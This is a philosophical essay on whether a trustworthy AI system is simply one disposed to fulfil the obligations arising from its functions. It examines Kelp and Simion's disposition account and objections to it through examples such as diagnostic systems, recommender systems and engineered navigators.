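# Is a trustworthy AI system just one disposed to meet its obligations?

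## Trust, reliance and what it would mean to reduce trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the quality that makes a person or thing fit to be trusted. Philosophers have studied it mostly in people, but governments and companies now ask for it in artificial intelligence (AI) as well. The European Commission's expert group on AI, for example, wrote an assessment list for trustworthy AI with seven requirements, including transparency, privacy and accountability. Such lists give no general account of trustworthiness. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) propose one in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. On their view, an AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to fulfil the obligations that come from its functions. A diagnostic system's function is to recognise tumours, so it ought to recognise them, and a strong disposition to do so makes it trustworthy for that task.

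The proposal is short and does not mention whether the system cares about anyone, whether its function is good for its users, or whether the company behind it is honest. Other philosophers replied in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*, and much of the exchange is about whether such omissions are faults. The exchange rests on two older distinctions, between reliance and trust and between trust and trustworthiness.

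### Reliance and trust

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of people relying on a chair to hold them and on the weather not to turn freezing in an afternoon. Many philosophers would say that neither involves trust. To rely on something is to act on a prediction, even a hesitant one, about how it will behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the philosopher Richard Holton thinks that someone who relies on an event needs only to plan around the supposition that it will happen, and may still have doubts.

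Most philosophers think trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as the philosopher Katherine Hawley put it. One of her examples shows what that factor might be. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. A colleague who has eaten them for months has good evidence that John will bring them tomorrow, may skip making lunch, and will be disappointed if he brings none. But John never committed to feeding anybody, so the colleague has no right to expect sandwiches of him and no grounds for complaint if he doesn't bring them.

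Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, retell the case to distinguish predictive from normative expectations. A predictive expectation is the belief that John will bring sandwiches, which his long record of bringing them can warrant. A normative expectation is the view that he ought to bring them, which only a norm requiring him to do so can warrant. The colleague has the predictive expectation but is not entitled to the normative one, so relying on John to bring lunch is reasonable, but trusting him to do so is inappropriate.

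In an earlier version of the case, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley shows what would have to change. One colleague regularly brings too much food because he is a bad judge of quantities, and the other eats the leftovers. Suppose the two also enjoy eating together, and the first describes what he plans to bring the next day while the second says how much he is looking forward to it. Even if the food is no more predictable than before, the first colleague has now made something like a commitment, and the other can reasonably expect an apology if he turns up without lunch.

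People can also have a normative expectation without a predictive one. *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, from the University of St Andrews, gives the example of a politician who has committed himself to acting democratically but has a long record of corruption. Citizens think he should keep the commitment but do not count on him to do it. For Hawley this is distrust, which differs from simply not relying on someone. People do not rely on their friends to buy them champagne five days a week, but it would be odd to say that they therefore distrust their friends.

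Some conduct also calls for neither trust nor distrust. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, imagines being cross with a colleague who failed to remind her of a meeting. The colleague had no obligation to remind her, so her silence does not make her untrustworthy. Sending the reminder might have shown kindness rather than trustworthiness. Similarly, saying that an AI system is not trustworthy can mean either that it falls short of a standard or that the standard does not apply to it.

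Some philosophers, unlike Hawley, distinguish trust from reliance by the motives of the trusted party, usually goodwill, and tie trust to the possibility of betrayal. Paul Faulkner accepts two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is reliance together with the belief that the other party will come through, and affective trust adds the normative expectation. On his account, the sandwich-eater does trust John, in the predictive sense.

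### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the truster, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing they might trust. The two ought to go together but often do not. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023) point out in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* that the victim of a well-executed con may have every reason to trust a swindler. Kelp and Simion describe the reverse case, in which a practical joker fills an impeccably trustworthy person's neighbourhood with evidence that she is a crook. People who have seen the evidence would be wrong to trust her, even though she is as trustworthy as ever. Kelp and Simion compare this to a claim that is true although nobody is justified in believing it.

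A survey of how many patients trust a diagnostic system therefore measures something about the patients and cannot establish whether the system deserves their trust.

A good result doesn't show that someone is trustworthy, either. In an example from Simion and Willard-Kyle, George agrees to look after a dog while its owner is on holiday, and manages it only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure that he does. George is still not trustworthy with dogs, and the owner's trust in him has not fully succeeded. The example suggests that trustworthiness is something about a person that would also show on other occasions, which is one reason to think of it as a disposition.

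The two notions are still closely linked. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* observes that philosophers wrote a great deal about trust and little about trustworthiness, so readers have to infer their views on trustworthiness from their views on trust. For example, a philosopher who thinks that trusting someone means counting on their goodwill will expect a trustworthy person to have goodwill. Disagreement over the extra factor in trust therefore leads to disagreement over what a trustworthy AI system must have. In both debates it helps to name the task, for AI systems as well as people, since a surgeon may be extremely trustworthy at surgery but not at returning books.

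### What a reduction claims

To reduce trustworthiness to a disposition is to claim that trustworthiness is nothing more than that disposition. Kelp and Simion's version, the disposition account, commits them to three claims. A disposition to fulfil its obligations to do a task is necessary for an AI system to be trustworthy for that task. A strong enough disposition of this kind is also sufficient. And trustworthy systems are trustworthy because they have this disposition. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, accordingly states the account with "if and only if", and Simion and Willard-Kyle say outright that the definition of the highest degree of trustworthiness gives necessary and sufficient conditions.

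Choi offers a case against necessity, in which a system is trustworthy but lacks the disposition to meet its obligations. Two devices have equally strong tendencies to navigate vehicles, but device A has an obligation to navigate and device B does not. Choi thinks that B is at least as trustworthy at navigating as A, and probably more so. If that is right, a system can be trustworthy for a task that it has no obligation to do, and the account is false as it stands. Hawley's remark about the meeting supports the opposite view, since device B looks much like the colleague who sends reminders that nobody could demand of her. One might call B helpful without calling it trustworthy.

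To show that the disposition to meet obligations is not sufficient for trustworthiness, a critic needs a system that has the disposition but is not trustworthy. The best-known candidate is YouTube's recommender system, which Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, describes as optimised to keep people watching and so to earn advertising revenue. Researchers have linked this to its recommending conspiracy videos out of proportion to what viewers searched for. Carter regards the system as a paradigm of untrustworthy AI, even though it might fulfil its function perfectly. Kelp and Simion reply that it is maximally trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, and that their account is right to say so. Such cases depend heavily on the task in question, since few people who call the recommender untrustworthy mean that it fails to keep them watching.

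Because the account treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree, a comparison can count against it as strongly as an outright counterexample. If two systems had the same obligations and equally strong dispositions to meet them, but one was clearly more trustworthy, something besides the disposition would have to explain the difference.

The claim that the disposition explains trustworthiness needs a different test, because it could be false even if no such case existed. If a regulator approved every trustworthy system and no others, its approval would be a perfect sign of trustworthiness. But the approval would not make any system trustworthy, because the regulator approves these systems for being trustworthy already. Simion and Kelp make a similar point against the lists of properties that governments and companies publish. A list might pick out exactly the right systems without explaining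 why explainability, say, belongs on it and transparency does not. They answer that a property belongs on the list when a system needs it to meet its obligations. People whom a credit-scoring system turns down for a mortgage need to know why so that they can improve their score, so such a system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable. A medical diagnostic system may have no such obligation to patients, who would understand little of how it works however much anyone explained.

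A critic could grant that the disposition and trustworthiness always occur together and still reject this answer. Perhaps, for instance, only conscientious developers produce systems that are strongly disposed to meet their obligations. The critic could then argue that the developers' conscientiousness makes the systems trustworthy and that the disposition is a symptom of it. Choosing between the two explanations would require arguing about which one explains more, since by hypothesis both fit every actual system.

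A reduction must also describe the disposition without presupposing trustworthiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about Nancy Potter, who treats trustworthiness as a virtue and describes the trustworthy person as one "who can be counted on". Saying that others can count on someone is very close to saying that she is trustworthy. The disposition account looks safer here, because one can say what a tumour detector is supposed to do without mentioning trust.

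### Three answers

Simion and Kelp think the disposition is enough. They argue that manufacturing robots and self-driving cars can be trustworthy or untrustworthy whether or not they have wills or characters, so an account that requires goodwill or virtue is too demanding. Their view is close to Hawley's in *How to be trustworthy*, where trustworthiness is a matter of avoiding unfulfilled commitments, although they doubt that her account carries over well to AI. The sandwich case gives them a further argument. If normative expectation separates trust from reliance, and if functions create norms for how a system should work, then people can have warranted normative expectations of AI systems and can trust them in the full sense. The weak point is that "should" may be ambiguous. A heart should pump blood, but it is far from obvious that this is the same "should" that would have applied to John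 if he had promised to bring lunch.

Other critics accept that trustworthiness has a place in the discussion of AI but deny that the disposition is enough for it, and they disagree about what is missing. One possible requirement, based on Carter's recommender example, is that a system's function must serve the people who rely on it. Other philosophers would require goodwill, or responsiveness to the fact that somebody is counting on the system. Fei Song argues in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy agents around it. Many existing systems have functions that serve their users, but a requirement of goodwill probably excludes every system now in use. Song accepts that these systems are not trustworthy in themselves and applies the word to the whole network of people, institutions and technology.

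On the remaining view, AI systems can only be reliable or unreliable, so the question of what makes them trustworthy does not arise. Simion and Kelp attribute this view to Ryan, who argued in 2020 that no proper account of trust applies to AI and that people should speak only of relying on it. Carter sketches, without endorsing, the argument that if trust requires vulnerability to betrayal, and things without agency cannot betray anyone, then "trustworthy AI" is just a loose way of saying "reliable AI". Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that machinery can be relied on but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Kelp and Simion object that people say they trust their own car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck, and that the reliance-only view implies they are all mistaken. The objection has some force, but less than it seems to, because Faulkner's notion of predictive trust would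 allow the car owner's statement to be true while meaning little more than that the car is reliable.

What a patient should ask before following a diagnostic system's advice depends on which of the three answers is right. If a disposition to meet its obligations is enough to make the system trustworthy, she should find out what the system is for and how dependably it does that in cases like hers. If the disposition is not enough, she may need to ask more even when the system has an excellent record, such as whether its task includes catching her disease early or is mainly to keep down the hospital's costs. If the notion of trustworthiness does not apply to AI systems, she should judge the system on its accuracy and place her trust only in the doctors and the company. Kelp and Simion think that the patient's situation favours their account. AI systems already diagnose certain cancers much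 better than doctors do, people may refuse to rely on systems they do not trust, and an account on which these systems can be trustworthy would explain why trusting them is rational. This is a good reason to want such an account but weaker evidence that it is true, because a patient who knows the system's record already has a reason to follow its advice, whether or not she calls it trustworthy.

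## The disposition account and how it measures trustworthiness

Kelp and Simion set out their general account in *What Is Trustworthiness?*, a 2023 article in *Noûs*, and then extended it to AI. In both versions, someone is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if and only if she has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it. Real people and systems fall short of this ideal to different degrees, and the closer they come to it, the more trustworthy they are.

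### From the maximum to a threshold

Simion and Willard-Kyle, who restate the definitions, illustrate them with washing up. To be maximally trustworthy at doing the dishes is to have a maximally strong disposition to wash them when one has an obligation to. They explain the strength of a disposition as a probability, which one can write like this:

strength for a task = P(doing the task | having an obligation to do it, in suitable conditions)

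This measure counts only occasions when the obligation exists, so a teenager doesn't become more trustworthy by washing up on his sister's nights as well as his own. The phrase "in suitable conditions" means that some failures don't count against a person. Someone who misses one lunch out of ten because her neighbourhood suddenly went into lockdown is no less trustworthy than a friend who made it to all ten.

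Under the definition of degrees, the closer someone comes to the maximum, the more trustworthy she is. George usually washes up when he ought to, but not during the Eurovision final or when he is about to finish a book. Ann also lets the dishes wait for Eurovision, but never for a book, so she is more trustworthy than George. The definition ranks people but doesn't provide a scale for the differences between them. Someone with a strength of 0.98 is more trustworthy than someone with 0.96, but the definition doesn't determine whether that gap is the same size as the gap between 0.50 and 0.52. One could argue that the first gap is larger, because going from 0.96 to 0.98 halves the number of failures.

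Finally, the plain statement that someone is trustworthy at a task is true if she comes close enough to the maximum to pass a threshold set by the context. In Simion and Willard-Kyle's example, Ann and George face a higher standard as professional dishwashers in a restaurant than as somebody's teenage children. Philosophers call such a view contextualist because it allows the same sentence to be true in one conversation and false in another, even though the person it describes has not changed.

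Simion and Kelp apply this whole account to AI, where they take a system's obligations to come from its functions. Obligations don't have to be moral, even for people. In Simion and Willard-Kyle's example, a professional thief could be maximally trustworthy at fulfilling contracts to obtain illicit goods.

### Depth and breadth

People also call each other trustworthy without naming a task. Simion and Kelp hold that such a statement is true if the person's disposition to meet their obligations is close enough to the maximum for every task that counts. The context first determines which tasks count (breadth) and then how strong the disposition must be for each of them (depth).

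On the disposition account, the form of a statement about trustworthiness affects which tasks are relevant. "George is a trustworthy babysitter" is an attributive ascription, in which the noun supplies a domain, so the relevant tasks include watching and feeding the children. The speakers' practical interests also matter. Ann's patients and the people with a stake in her hospital may have different tasks in mind when they call her a trustworthy physician. "George is trustworthy" is a predicative ascription. It has no noun to supply a domain, so the relevant tasks depend only on the speakers' interests.

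Simion and Kelp also allow for several alternative sets of tasks in a context, so people can be trustworthy in different ways. One babysitter might qualify by cooking and handling bedtime, and another by helping with homework and driving the children to practice. Each has to do well enough on every task in at least one set.

In their reply to critics, Kelp and Simion say that attributive trustworthiness is the natural target for an account of AI, and they cite the phrase "trustworthy artificial intelligence". The phrase is a poor example because "artificial intelligence" covers tumour detectors, video recommenders and self-driving cars, which have hardly any tasks in common. "Babysitter" and "diagnostic system", by contrast, each imply a rough list of duties. Someone who asks whether an AI system is trustworthy, without saying what kind of system it is, has to rely on practical interests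 instead, just as with "George is trustworthy".

### A worked example

Suppose that two diagnostic systems, Alder and Birch, each have three obligations: to recognise large tumours, to recognise small tumours, and to flag scans that are too blurred to read. The staff of a clinic and of a mobile screening van are each considering both systems. At the clinic, a radiographer checks every scan for sharpness before the system receives it, so the doctors don't much mind if the system is bad at flagging. Nobody checks the scans in the van. All the numbers in this example are invented.

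| Task | Alder's strength | Birch's strength | Clinic's threshold | Van's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise large tumours | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Recognise small tumours | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Flag blurred scans | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

At the clinic, Alder passes on all three tasks and Birch fails on both kinds of tumour. In the van, Birch passes on all three and Alder fails on blurred scans. A doctor at the clinic who says "Alder is trustworthy and Birch is not" is right, and so is a nurse in the van who says the opposite. On a contextualist view, they do not disagree. A buyer would therefore learn very little from a certificate that called Alder trustworthy unless it also listed the tasks and the thresholds.

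The reversal is possible only because the clinic's thresholds differ from task to task. If a context applies one threshold to all three tasks, a system passes exactly when its weakest score is above that threshold. Alder's weakest score is 0.78 and Birch's is 0.87, so a threshold of 0.85 passes only Birch, and no single threshold passes Alder without Birch. To pass only Alder, a context must set different thresholds for different tasks or leave some tasks out.

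Averaging instead ranks Alder higher, even in the van, with a mean score of about 0.91 to Birch's 0.88 or so. An average lets excellent tumour recognition make up for poor flagging. If the two kinds of tumour are weighted equally, Birch ranks higher only when flagging carries more than half of the total weight.

Simion and Kelp's definition requires closeness to the maximum for every task that counts, so strength at one task cannot make up for weakness at another. This seems right for babysitters, since someone who cooks superbly but leaves a toddler alone by a pond is not a trustworthy babysitter. The rule looks harsh when the failed task is trivial, but a context can soften it by setting a low threshold for that task or by offering another set of tasks.

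A harder problem is how finely to divide the tasks. Suppose someone counts "dealing correctly with a scan" as one task, and that 5 per cent of the relevant scans are blurred while the rest show large and small tumours in equal numbers. Alder's strength for this single task is 0.97 and Birch's is 0.89. Alder now passes easily in the van, because its results on blurred scans are averaged with its much better results on the others. Neither system has changed, and the definitions don't rule out merging the tasks. Simion and Kelp can answer that the context also settles how to divide the tasks, since it selects the actions that are salient to the speakers. But then much of what the account implies about a particular system comes from the context and not from the system's dispositions.

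The account also has no formula for deciding which of two systems is more trustworthy overall. Simion and Kelp compare two diagnostic AIs that both work exactly as designed, though one cannot recognise even simple tumours. They conclude that the other is more trustworthy because it meets more of its obligations. That comparison is easy because the better system is presumably no worse at anything else. Alder and Birch are each better at something, and the definitions don't rank them until a context sets thresholds. This may be correct, since people often can't say which of two friends is more trustworthy until they know what the friend would have to do.

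### Tasks a system has no obligation to do

Neither Alder nor Birch has an obligation to drive a car. It seems absurd to call them trustworthy drivers, but one reading of the definition implies that they are. Logicians count "all of Mary's sisters are doctors" as true if Mary has no sisters, because she has no sister who is not a doctor. In the same way, Alder never breaks an obligation to drive, because it has none. If that is enough to fulfil its obligations to drive, Alder is maximally trustworthy at driving. On the other reading, an obligation has to exist before Alder can fulfil it, so Alder is not trustworthy at driving at all.

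Simion and Willard-Kyle left some room for the permissive reading when they wrote that nobody can be "(non-trivially)" trustworthy at a task without an obligation to do it. The qualifier suggests that one could still be trivially trustworthy. Kelp and Simion later took the stricter reading. They say that YouTube's recommender system has no function of preventing conspiracy theorising, so it has no obligation to prevent it and "trivially, then," is not disposed to comply. Choi also reads the account strictly, treating the obligation as a separate condition alongside the strength of the disposition. The probability formula does not decide between the readings, because calculating a conditional probability normally involves dividing by the probability of the condition, which is zero if the condition cannot occur.

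The best argument for the strict reading comes from Simion and Kelp's own criticism of Hawley, who holds that trustworthiness is avoiding unfulfilled commitments. They imagine a self-driving car that will not take on any commitment, such as driving someone to City Hall. It has no unfulfilled commitments, but it is plainly not trustworthy, and it is less trustworthy than a car that accepts commitments and sometimes fails to keep them. The permissive reading, on which a system with no obligations is maximally trustworthy, would leave their own account open to the same criticism. It would also make any object perfectly trustworthy in a role where it has no obligations.

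A third possibility is to measure every system by how it would perform if it had the obligation. This fits the idea of a disposition better than the other two. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a babysitter between jobs may still be strongly disposed to look after children whenever she has the obligation. On this measure, Alder would rate very poorly as a driver. Choi's device B, which navigates as well as device A but has no obligation to navigate, would be just as trustworthy as A, so it would no longer be a counterexample. Kelp and Simion cannot easily adopt this measure, because a car that refuses all commitments might keep them perfectly if it had any, and would then probably count as trustworthy after all.

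The strict reading has a problem when nobody names a task. Suppose a patient wants her diagnosis explained, but neither Alder nor Birch has an obligation to explain anything. If her interests determine which tasks count, both systems fail to explain and neither is trustworthy in her context, however well they find tumours. If only the tasks a system is obligated to do count, her wish for an explanation has no bearing on whether either system is trustworthy. Simion and Kelp's definitions suggest the first option, since they let practical interests select the tasks. But they also use the phrase "contextually relevant obligations", which suggests the second. In their reply to critics, Kelp and Simion concede that the recommender may be disposed to satisfy all its obligations, and that it is then hard to deny that it is maximally trustworthy overall. This concession depends on the second option.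 Under the first, a parent who cared about conspiracy theories could truly say that the recommender is not trustworthy, but anyone could make any system untrustworthy by caring about something outside its function.

### When obligations conflict or run out

Tumour detectors routinely face a mild conflict of obligations. A detector typically gives each scan a score and flags those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more tumours but also raises more false alarms. If the detector has obligations both to flag tumours and to pass healthy scans, changing the cut-off can strengthen one disposition only by weakening the other, unless the detector separates the two kinds of scan perfectly. The disposition account can describe this trade-off because it scores each task separately, but it does not determine where the cut-off should be. The context might even set thresholds for the two tasks that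 no existing detector can meet together, in which case none would be trustworthy in that context.

Conflicts between obligations on a single occasion are harder to handle. Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, describes someone who agrees to look after her friends' baby for two hours and must catch a train soon afterwards for an important meeting. The parents do not come back. Suppose she has also promised her colleagues that she will be at the meeting. She must then either break that promise or fail the parents, so if each task is scored separately, she loses some credit whichever she chooses.

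A defender of the account could say that the obligation to the baby cancels the other one, so that missing the meeting is no failure. This requires a ranking of obligations, and Simion and Kelp give only one such rule: if what designers intended conflicts with what has kept a kind of artefact in existence, the norms from the latter prevail. That rule does not help when two separate tasks conflict. The defender could instead treat the parents' absence as an unsuitable condition, like the lockdown. That works for rare accidents, but if conflicts are a regular part of a job, excluding them would leave out some of the occasions people most want to know about.

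It may be better to accept that even justified failures can make someone less trustworthy. A surgeon who is often on call is less trustworthy as a dinner guest than her neighbour, even if she is right to leave every time the hospital calls. Her hosts know this and don't think badly of her. This fits the disposition account, which ties trustworthiness to particular tasks and does not treat every shortfall as a moral fault.

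Shemmer is mainly concerned with cases that the instructions don't cover. Limor, who lives in Tokyo, asks her friend Deedee in Jerusalem to buy an expensive bouquet and take it to Samir. On the way, Deedee learns that Samir has died. The florist has closed for good, and the flowers would wilt before they reached Tokyo. Deedee throws them away and goes to the cinema. Her task had become impossible and she broke no instruction, but Shemmer thinks she acted in an untrustworthy way and that it would have been better, for example, to give the flowers to Samir's children. Doing as much of the task as possible isn't always right either. Someone whose boss wants four pastries for four important guests, but who finds only three, may do better to bring none, because one guest would take offence at being left out.

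Shemmer argues that Kelp and Simion cannot handle such cases by adding an obligation to deal well with the unexpected, because on their view trustworthiness to do a task involves only the obligation to do that task. Shemmer also gives a counterexample to any view that makes trustworthiness a matter of fulfilling obligations. In *The Godfather*, Michael Corleone asks Al Neri to kill Don Barzini. Suppose a police car turns up and prevents the murder, and Neri has only moral obligations. Those obligations require him to tell the police about the plan, but telling them is clearly not the trustworthy thing to do.

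The Neri case is a weaker objection than the bouquet case. Kelp and Simion can reply that Neri acquired an obligation, though not a moral one, when he accepted the job, much as the professional thief did. Shemmer anticipates this reply and answers, fairly it seems, that the view is incomplete until its defenders specify which obligations come with being entrusted with something. Shemmer instead proposes, roughly, that a trustworthy person does what the truster, given their aim, would have wanted if they had foreseen the situation.

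The account has the same gap for AI systems. A scan might show a new type of implant that Alder's designers didn't anticipate. Kelp and Simion say that a thing with a function ought to fulfil it when working normally in normal conditions. If the implant makes conditions abnormal, Alder violates no obligation whatever it does, even if it confidently reports a tumour that isn't there. Most doctors would probably find a system that asked for help more trustworthy. The account can explain this only if asking for help is one of Alder's obligations.

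### Luck and willingness

All these definitions concern what a person or system is like rather than what it does on one occasion. Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to the disposition and too little to its exercise. As with George and the dog, a good result is not enough. A lender wants the borrower to repay out of trustworthiness, but even a perfectly trustworthy borrower might repay a particular loan only because somebody threatened him.

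Carter therefore assesses a response to trust by whether it succeeds, whether it is competent, and whether it is apt, which means that it succeeds because it is competent. If a borrower carefully enters the right bank details, but one computer glitch diverts the payment and a second sends it back to the right account, the repayment is successful and competent but not apt. If the borrower tries to send the money to the wrong account and sends it to the right one by mistake, the repayment is successful but not competent. Carter applies the same three standards to the truster. A naive person who happens to pick the only honest man in a village of tricksters has trusted successfully but not competently.

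This adds to the disposition account more than it competes with it. Carter agrees that being trustworthy is having some disposition, and says in a commentary on Simion and Kelp's paper on AI that they largely succeed. The addition helps in judging single outputs. If Alder correctly flags a scan as showing a tumour, but does so because of a smudge in the corner, the patient benefits and Alder may be as strong at the task as ever. The result still does not come from the ability that makes Alder worth trusting.

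The social scientist Diego Gambetta would add a requirement to the disposition account. Carter reports, as do Simion and Willard-Kyle, that Gambetta held in 1988 that trustworthy people are disposed to fulfil their commitments "willingly", though not necessarily out of goodwill. On Kelp and Simion's view, a person who keeps her word grudgingly is just as trustworthy as one who keeps it gladly, provided that their dispositions are equally strong. In practice they rarely are, because the grudging person is more likely to stop once nobody is checking, and the disposition account already counts that against her. If she would keep her word just as dependably with nobody watching, it is hard to see how her reluctance makes her less trustworthy, even if it makes her less pleasant company. For AI systems, Gambetta's requirement also depends on what "willingly" means. If it requires having a will,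 it probably excludes every current diagnostic system. If it requires only that nothing is done against one's will, every one of them meets it, as does any object without a will.

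## How an AI system could have obligations

The disposition account applies to AI systems only if they have obligations, and it is not obvious that they do. People acquire obligations by making promises, taking jobs or having children, none of which a tumour detector does. A natural starting point is Katherine Hawley's account, which is based on commitments. Simion and Kelp examine it before offering their own.

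### Commitments

For Hawley, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments. She must be diligent in keeping the commitments she has and cautious about making new ones, so that she doesn't promise more than she is competent to do. Her motives don't matter, so someone who keeps her word only for fear of gossip can still be trustworthy. Simion and Kelp think that ignoring motives makes the account easier to extend to AI than accounts that require goodwill or virtue.

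AI systems do not literally commit themselves to anything, but a system's design might give it obligations, just as a promise gives a person obligations. A diagnostic system would then be "committed" to identifying tumours because its designers intended it to.

Simion and Kelp object that designs can be bad. Suppose one tumour detector is designed in a way that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest and most common tumours, while another recognises them easily. Both work exactly as designed, so both keep all their commitments, and the account wrongly implies that they are equally trustworthy. In a worse case, the design makes the detector crash whenever it encounters a common tumour, so it would keep a commitment by crashing.

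Hawley can answer that people take on some commitments indirectly, through their roles. A new doctor, for example, commits herself to taking on commitments to future patients. Perhaps a detector has a similar commitment to recognise common tumours, simply because it is a cancer-diagnostic system. Simion and Kelp reply that if an AI system's commitments come from design plans, this one would have to come from a plan for the whole kind. Engineers draw up plans for particular models, but nobody has drawn up one for tumour detectors in general.

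Their last objection is the one about the self-driving car that avoids unfulfilled commitments only by accepting none.

These objections work against commitments that come from design plans, but Hawley's defenders have other options. They could say that each new tumour detector gets its commitments from the history of tumour detectors rather than from a plan. Simion and Kelp could hardly object, since they go on to use that history as a source of obligations. Alternatively, the commitment could belong to the manufacturer. A company that sells a product as a tumour detector implies to hospitals that it will find common tumours. This naturally explains what is wrong with the flawed detector, but it means that the company, not the detector, breaks a commitment.

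### Functions

Simion and Kelp replace commitments with functions. They start by observing that hearts, washing machines and even social practices can work properly or malfunction, and they distinguish two sources of the standards for working properly.

The heart has an etiological function, meaning one that comes from its history. Hearts pumped blood in our ancestors, which benefited them, and that benefit helps explain why there are still hearts. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) says that pumping blood is what the heart is there for, and that natural selection explains what "there for" means. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not a function of the heart because the noise did not help our ancestors survive.

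A thing's function sets a norm for it, which is to work in the way that reliably achieves that function in normal conditions. A heart, for example, should beat at a certain rate while connected to arteries and veins. A heart that beats far too slowly breaks this norm and is malfunctioning. A donor heart packed in ice doesn't pump, but it doesn't break the norm because the conditions aren't normal. Simion and Kelp apply the same reasoning to the practice of telling people things. The practice has survived because it gave hearers knowledge, so it malfunctions when speakers tell people things they don't know to be true.

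Artefacts also have design functions, which come from their designers' intentions and don't depend on past success. Simion and Kelp point out that a museum of failed inventions is full of things with design functions they never fulfilled.

A knife has both kinds of function. Its designer intended it to cut, and earlier knives were useful to people because they cut, which helps explain why knives still exist. The design norm requires the knife to work as its designer intended, and the etiological norm requires it to work in a way that reliably cuts. The two norms usually agree, but if a designer chooses a metal so soft that the blade goes blunt after one loaf of bread, the knife works just as the designer planned and still breaks the etiological norm.

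Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological norm prevails in such conflicts. They argue that a thing with a function should above all fulfil it reliably, and that only the etiological norm guarantees a way of working that does so. They add that designers who discover a more reliable way of working tend to adopt it in later generations. Recognising tumours helps to explain why cancer-diagnostic systems still exist, so on their view the flawed detector breaks an obligation even though it follows its design. The history of these systems sets a standard for all of them without requiring a shared design plan.

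The rule is convincing when the designer's purpose matches the one the kind has historically served, as with the soft knife. It is less convincing when the two differ. A theatre's stage knife is blunt on purpose, and it would be silly to call it defective because earlier knives cut. Simion and Kelp would presumably say that it belongs to a different kind, stage props. But then the maker of the flawed detector could say that it too belongs to a different kind, detectors of rare tumours, and fulfils that kind's function perfectly. A hospital might even want to run one alongside an ordinary detector.

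The account therefore needs a way to sort AI systems into kinds. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sorts them by "techno-function", the technical capability their designers intended, such as predicting individual credit risk. This would let the maker of the flawed detector escape, because the designers' intentions would determine the detector's kind. Ferrario also uses trustworthiness to decide when two systems of a kind count as the same system. Simion and Kelp could not adopt that part, because they want functions to explain trustworthiness.

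The first item of a kind also has no predecessors from which to determine its function. Philosophers often illustrate this with Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that comes into existence by chance. Its heart pumps blood but has no ancestors, so on the etiological view it has no function. Simion and Kelp can say that the first tumour detector at least had a design function, but a flaw in its design would not have counted against it in the way the same flaw would count against a detector today.

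Functions can also change. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses law as a kind of artefact, reports that even theorists who more or less equate an artefact's proper function with its design function accept that use can eventually replace the design function. Etiological accounts of function explain such changes well. If factories now make pipe cleaners mainly because children use them for crafts, then crafts have become part of what pipe cleaners are for.

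### The lists of requirements

Simion and Kelp claim that functions also explain the lists of requirements that governments and companies publish. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group issued ethics guidelines with seven requirements, which cover transparency, privacy, accountability, human control over the system, safety and robustness, fair treatment of different groups, and effects on society and the environment.

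Simion and Kelp hold that a property belongs on the list for a kind of system if having it is part of how systems of that kind work, and their working that way explains why the kind still exists. The list can therefore differ from kind to kind. This is how they explain why credit-scoring systems plausibly must be explainable to applicants, while diagnostic systems need not be explainable to patients. Choi, who is otherwise critical of the account, considers this unifying explanation a real strength, though not a decisive one.

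It works best for robustness, since a detector that fails whenever a scan is slightly grainy cannot recognise tumours reliably. It also covers some kinds of unfairness. A detector that misses more tumours in women than in men does its job badly for women.

Privacy is more difficult, because a detector could find every tumour and still leak the scans. Simion and Kelp would have to say that protecting data helps to explain why such detectors still exist. Perhaps it does, if hospitals would have stopped buying detectors that leaked. But hospitals would have stopped because patients have a right to privacy or because the law protects it, so the requirement would come from the right or the law. As for the environment, hospitals would probably still buy detectors that used twice as much electricity. Simion and Kelp can accept that this item doesn't belong on the list for detectors, but their account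 would then be correcting the published list rather than explaining it.

The credit-scoring example has a similar weakness. Lenders use these systems to predict who will repay, and a score can predict repayment just as well without an explanation. Applicants do benefit from explanations, but Simion and Kelp offer no historical evidence that this benefit has kept credit-scoring systems in existence. In the United States, the law entitles rejected applicants to the reasons. A system that could not supply them might not survive there, but the requirement would again come from the law.

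### The engineered navigator

Choi doubts that functions create obligations. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being and makes her intent on spending her whole life navigating vehicles. She survives because of her navigating skills. Neither fact gives her an obligation to navigate. The AI in a GPS device is similar, since programmers made it to navigate and it continues to exist because it navigates. Choi sees no reason why it should have an obligation that she lacks.

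The example needs a small change, because a thing gets its etiological function from earlier things of the same kind, and this woman has no predecessors. But we can imagine a family of engineered navigators in which each generation exists because the previous one navigated well. The youngest would have navigation as her etiological function and would still be free to become a baker.

Choi considers several ways of deriving the obligation and rejects them all. If the GPS has a positive attitude towards navigating well, it has a goal, and not pursuing that goal would be irrational. That makes navigating rational for the GPS, but not obligatory.

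Another way to derive an AI system's obligations starts from a law in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that requires robots to protect their own existence. A GPS protects its existence by working well, so it would be obliged to work well. But the argument needs a reason why the GPS must protect its existence. If the reason is that its programmers made it to benefit people, the argument assumes that programming creates obligations, which is what it was supposed to prove. If the reason is that the AI is valuable in itself, then an AI that would survive however badly it worked would have no obligation to work well.

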